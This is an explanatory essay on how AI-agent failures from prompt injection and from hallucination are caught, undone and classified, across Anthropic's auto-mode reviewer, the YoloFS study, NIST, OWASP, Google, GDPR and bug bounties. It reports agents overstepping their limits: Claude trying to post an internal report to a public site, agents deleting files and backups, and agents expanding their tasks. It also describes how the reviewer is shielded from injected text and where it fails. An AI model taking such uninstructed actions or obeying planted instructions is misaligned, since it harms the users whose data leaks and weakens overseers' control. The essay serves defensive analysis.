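In Anthropic's auto mode, which replaces manual approval, a second model reviews risky actions before they run. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, an attacker has injected instructions, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. The reviewer can block the action without determining which reason applies.

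In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. An earlier version did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

Auto mode has also stopped harmful actions that involved no attacker. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Filtering for planted instructions would not have prevented this leak, because it would have resulted from Claude's misjudgment.

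In this design, Anthropic accepted a weaker check on hallucination in return for better protection against injection. To keep planted text from influencing the reviewer, Anthropic shows it only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the tool results or the agent's own explanations. If a user asks Claude to cancel a job without naming it, and Claude tries to cancel job "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether Claude found that name in a search or made it up.

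The reviewer partly makes up for this by treating anything the agent chose itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. Applied strictly to the payroll request, that policy would stop both wrong addresses, but also the right one if the manager had written only "the accountant". An ordinary program could resolve this by checking the address against the directory and passing the reviewer only a yes or no, so the reviewer wouldn't read any text an attacker could have written.

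### Undoing the damage

No safeguard will stop every harmful action, so a company also needs a way to undo some of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Wrong actions by the model were a cause in 130 reports and prompt injection in 21. These counts don't measure how common each cause is, because people notice a missing folder more easily than a stolen password, and some reports describe demonstrations by researchers. Many of the wrong actions were misjudgments, such as expanding the task, rather than hallucinations.

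Where the outcome was known, the harm was unrecoverable in 40% of cases and took substantial effort to repair in another 29%. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. It also records the state of the files as the agent works, so the agent can inspect what a command did and restore an earlier state.

One safeguard keeps an agent's changes in a temporary area, where the user can reject them. In tests on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive effect, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the agent's goal, but they stayed in the temporary area. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without the safeguard and needed less input from the user.

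YoloFS can restore a file whether the agent deleted it because of a planted instruction, a false belief or a bad decision. But the user still has to notice the damage before accepting the changes, and backups have to be stored where the agent can't delete them. At PocketOS, the agent could delete the backups.

Leaks can't be undone because, as Zhong and colleagues write, "a leaked credential cannot be unread". The company can replace a leaked password, but it can't give employees new salary histories. For email, the closest thing to an undo is a delay before sending. If the mail server holds the payroll file for ten minutes and alerts the manager that the recipient is new, the manager has time to cancel the message. After delivery, the company can only ask the recipient to delete the file.

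## How standards, law and bug bounties classify the two

After the payroll file leaks, the company has to decide what kind of incident to record and whom to tell. Some official categories depend on the cause of a leak, so the company can't apply them until it knows whether there was an attack. Others depend only on the effect, so the leak is classified the same way whether prompt injection or hallucination caused it.

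### NIST's three categories

In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies and researchers for information about agent security. NIST sorted the risks specific to agents into three groups:

1. Adversarial attacks during training or use, such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection.
2. Models with backdoors that someone placed in them intentionally.
3. Uncompromised models whose behaviour may still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability.

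Version A of the payroll leak belongs in the first group. Version B fits the third group if the wording is read literally, since nobody had compromised the model and the file lost its confidentiality. But NIST's examples for that group are models that pursue misaligned objectives or exhibit specification gaming, which means meeting a goal as stated while defeating its purpose, and a model that makes up an address does neither. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, which announced the request, describes the third group more plainly as actions that harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". It gives the same two examples, and neither text mentions hallucination.

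A reply from Princeton, *RFC AI Agent Security*, objected to this focus and argued that an agent can be a threat without being misaligned, because it may behave differently each time it runs on identical inputs. In its example, an airline's customer-service agent handles the same refund request five times, approving it three times and refusing it twice. The airline then enforces its rule only some of the time, which is a security weakness even if nobody has noticed it yet.

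### Does NIST's definition of an incident leave the agent out?

In its reply of March 2026, Anthropic argued more broadly that NIST's existing frameworks cover outside attackers and people who deliberately misuse a system, but have no category for a working agent that does harm within its permissions. Its main evidence was the definition of a cybersecurity incident that NIST took from a 2014 federal law for its incident response guide. On Anthropic's account, the definition centres on events that happen "without lawful authority" and jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information.

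An agent using access that its user granted arguably has lawful authority, so the first test fails. The second can also fail, because an agent that works out salaries from documents it was allowed to open hasn't breached confidentiality in the technical sense.

Anthropic found similar gaps elsewhere. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks leaves out failures caused by design flaws, and the agency's guidance on misuse excludes accidental harm. A draft of its 2024 profile of generative AI risks included misaligned goals, but the final version did not. All seven examples of incidents in NIST's incident-response guide begin with "an attacker".

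The third group in NIST's request for information shows that NIST was aware of the problem two months before Anthropic replied. This doesn't refute Anthropic's criticism, which was about the published frameworks, because the request contains only questions.

The second half of the definition, which Anthropic's reply doesn't mention, is a better answer to Anthropic. An event also counts as an incident if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies. This half has no condition about lawful authority. If the payroll company's policy allows payroll data to go only to the accountant, version B violates it, whatever permissions the assistant had.

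Version B also fits the first half better than Anthropic's examples do. The file is plainly no longer confidential, and the manager authorised a message to the accountant, not to a stranger. The criticism is strongest for misjudgments, such as when an agent interprets a deletion request too broadly, because the company may have no policy against deleting old email and the user did ask for a deletion.

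NIST's 2024 profile lists hallucination, which it calls confabulation, as a separate risk from information security, the category that includes prompt injection. The profile treats confabulation mainly as false content that misleads a reader, but an assistant that emails a file to an address it made up may do so without first showing the address to anyone.

### NIST's publications since March

In May, NIST summarised the replies in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It found that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that established security practices need adapting. Among other things, respondents wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation and to promote standards.

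In October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gave a definition that covers much of Anthropic's missing category. It was published by NIST, NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency). It uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier documents used "AI", because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to make the change (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

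The document introduces the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the policies (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures its operator set to define the task or keep people in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. According to a footnote, actions that result from prompt injection or deliberate backdoors count as instructed, so the document does not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

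This separates the two payroll leaks by cause. In version A an adversary directed the agent, so the leak is an ordinary cybersecurity incident and not a control incident. In version B nobody told the assistant to use that address, and sending salaries to a stranger surely breaks at least an implicit policy. NIST, NSA and CISA recognize that an agent can cause a cybersecurity incident in the course of a control incident, so version B would probably be both. If the made-up address didn't exist and the message bounced, the company could record a "near-miss", which the document defines as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

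The fit isn't perfect. The document's examples include unauthorised financial transactions and exploiting a misconfiguration, which suggests it was meant to cover agents that overstep their limits more than agents that get a fact wrong. An agent that misreads an ambiguous deletion request is even harder to classify, because the operator did tell it to delete something. The practices are voluntary and aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although they may also apply to companies that only use such agents.

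A definition based on who directed the action also requires someone to find out who did. In *Agent Security RFI*, a reply to NIST, the think tank CNAS warned that the root causes of agent failures are harder to find than those of ordinary software failures, and that it can be unclear whether an agent is compromised. For example, a company that kept only the email its agent sent could not tell whether it had had a control incident.

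In November NIST published a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), and is taking comments on it until December 18. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft now concentrates on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them. The taxonomy classifies attacks by their stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so a failure without an attacker has no natural place in it. NIST therefore now has one document on attacks and another on agents that aren't under attack, though the second covers much more than hallucination.

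### OWASP and Google: categories based on effect

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has separate entries for prompt injection and misinformation in the 2025 edition of its top ten for language-model applications. The misinformation entry covers false information produced by models, so hallucination fits there. The prompt injection entry begins with user prompts that alter a model's behaviour "in unintended ways". That opening doesn't require an attacker, so it is broader than the definition used for version A and could include harmless text that an agent obeys by accident.

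A third entry, OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, covers both hallucination and prompt injection, which it lists as common triggers. It describes a weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output cause damage, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". It attributes the weakness to developers giving the agent too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy.

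OWASP's example is an assistant that only needs to summarise a user's mail but uses a plugin that can also send it. An attacker's email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. OWASP suggests using a plugin that can only read mail, limiting the login to reading, or requiring the user to press "send" on every message. The first two would also stop the assistant from sending mail to an address it had hallucinated. The payroll company's assistant has to send mail, so the company can only use manual approval.

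The entry attributes hallucination to badly written prompts or "a poorly-performing model". This explanation is too narrow, since good models with clear instructions also hallucinate, but the recommended limits don't depend on this explanation.

The 2026 edition of OWASP's top 10 risks for LLM applications, published in August, moved excessive agency from sixth to third. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and misinformation seventh, up from ninth. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked injection first even though relatively few recorded incidents involved it.

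This was the first edition to check the experts' ranking against a large set of real incidents. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said in the announcement by OWASP (2026) that expert judgment and the incident record agreed most clearly on excessive agency. This may be partly because the category is easier to apply. Someone classifying an incident can see that an agent did something damaging with access it didn't need, but often can't see whether planted text or a hallucination led to it.

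Google also classifies risks by their effect. Its 2025 paper on agent security, by Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive, names rogue actions and disclosure of sensitive data as the two main risks. It defines rogue actions as "unintended, harmful, or policy-violating agent behaviors" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*). Prompt injection is a key cause, and misunderstanding is another. An agent asked to "email Mike about the project update" may pick the wrong Mike and share sensitive information with him. The passages Willison quotes don't name hallucination as a cause, but an email to a recipient the agent made up would also fit the definition.

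Google's main safeguard mostly follows the same logic. Software intercepts each tool call and applies fixed rules, for example blocking any purchase over $500 and asking the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. These rules work the same way whether the purchase results from an attack or an error. But another of Google's example rules blocks external email after the agent has processed data from a known suspicious source, which would not help in version B, where every source was genuine.

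### The GDPR and accidental disclosure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't require an attacker either. Article 4 defines a personal data breach as a breach of security leading to outcomes that include "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration" and unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The grammar leaves unclear whether "accidental" also applies to disclosure. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, counts accidental disclosure as a breach of confidentiality in its guidelines on notification.

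The remaining condition is a breach of security. Regulators treat it as a breach when an employee sends an email to the wrong person, even though nobody broke in, so version B could meet this condition too.

The Board's 2021 guidelines include two examples of breaches that involved no attack. In one, a public employment office emailed jobseekers about a training course and mistakenly attached a file with the personal details, including social security numbers, of more than 60,000 people. The Board considered the risk high, so the office had to notify the regulator and the people affected. In the other, the organiser of a language course sent a list of 15 participants to former participants instead of to the hotel, and the Board thought an internal record was enough.

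These guidelines discuss mistakes by people, so applying them to an agent is an inference, though it seems a safe one. The GDPR's duty of security covers both accidental and unlawful risks, and it requires organisational as well as technical measures. An assistant that makes up an address exposes the same salaries as a clerk who mistypes one, and the definition doesn't depend on who or what sent the message. The recipient can also be inside the company, as in the Meta incident.

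Not every hallucination about a person is a breach. If the assistant tells the manager a made-up salary, it hasn't disclosed or lost any real data. The problem is accuracy, which the GDPR treats as a separate duty. But if the assistant overwrites the correct salary in the payroll records with the made-up one, that is an accidental alteration and therefore a breach. If it emails the payroll file to an address that doesn't exist and the message bounces, there has probably been no disclosure.

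The cause still matters when the company assesses the risk. As adopted in 2016, the regulation gives the company 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring companies to notify regulators only of high-risk breaches, within 96 hours. The Board advises companies to consider the recipient's likely intentions. An attacker who deliberately obtained account numbers is more dangerous than a stranger who received them by chance. But the stranger's intentions are unknown, so the company can't assume version B is harmless.

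The GDPR lets the company report what it knows and supply the rest in stages, so it can notify the regulator while it is still rerunning the agent to find the cause.

### What bug bounties pay for

Bug bounties, in which companies pay outside researchers to report flaws, distinguish most clearly between prompt injection and hallucination. OpenAI's first bounty terms, from April 2023, explicitly excluded hallucinations, such as a model falsely appearing to run code or reveal secrets. In March 2026, OpenAI added a separate safety bounty that pays for prompt injection by a third party if the attack hijacks a victim's agent at least half the time.

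Google's October 2023 reward criteria accepted prompt injections that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account. They excluded hallucinations and other false content that researchers produce in their own sessions. In October 2025, Google launched a dedicated AI bounty whose top category is "rogue actions", defined as attacks that alter a victim's account or data. Google's security paper also counts it as a rogue action when an agent emails the wrong person by mistake, but the bounty does not cover such errors.

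Microsoft's 2023 bounty for its Bing chatbot made a similar distinction, excluding answers that were merely inaccurate and injections that affected only the person typing them. Anthropic's model-safety bounty, expanded in August 2024, paid for universal jailbreaks, which work across many topics. Neither version of the payroll leak is a jailbreak. Companies often revise such terms, but none of these four programmes offered a reward for an ordinary hallucination.

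Bug bounties have good reasons to treat prompt injection and hallucination differently. A security team can reproduce an attack, fix the route it used and test the fix. A single made-up address gives the team much less to work with. Anyone can get a chatbot to say something false, so paying for hallucinations would also attract a large number of worthless reports.

Some hallucinations, though, expose a flaw that software could fix, such as a mail tool that sends payroll files to new recipients without any check. A bug bounty program might pay a researcher who exploited that flaw with a planted email, but not one who reported it using version B. Researchers therefore have a reason to look for attacks, but little reason to document harm that happens without an attacker.

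How a failure is classified affects whether and where it gets recorded. EchoLeak, the injection flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Anuraag Gupta's loss of files became public because he wrote about it himself. In the public reports of this kind that Zhong and colleagues examined, the model's own wrong actions far outnumbered prompt injections. A company that estimated its risks from vulnerability reports alone would conclude that agents rarely do harm unless someone attacks them.
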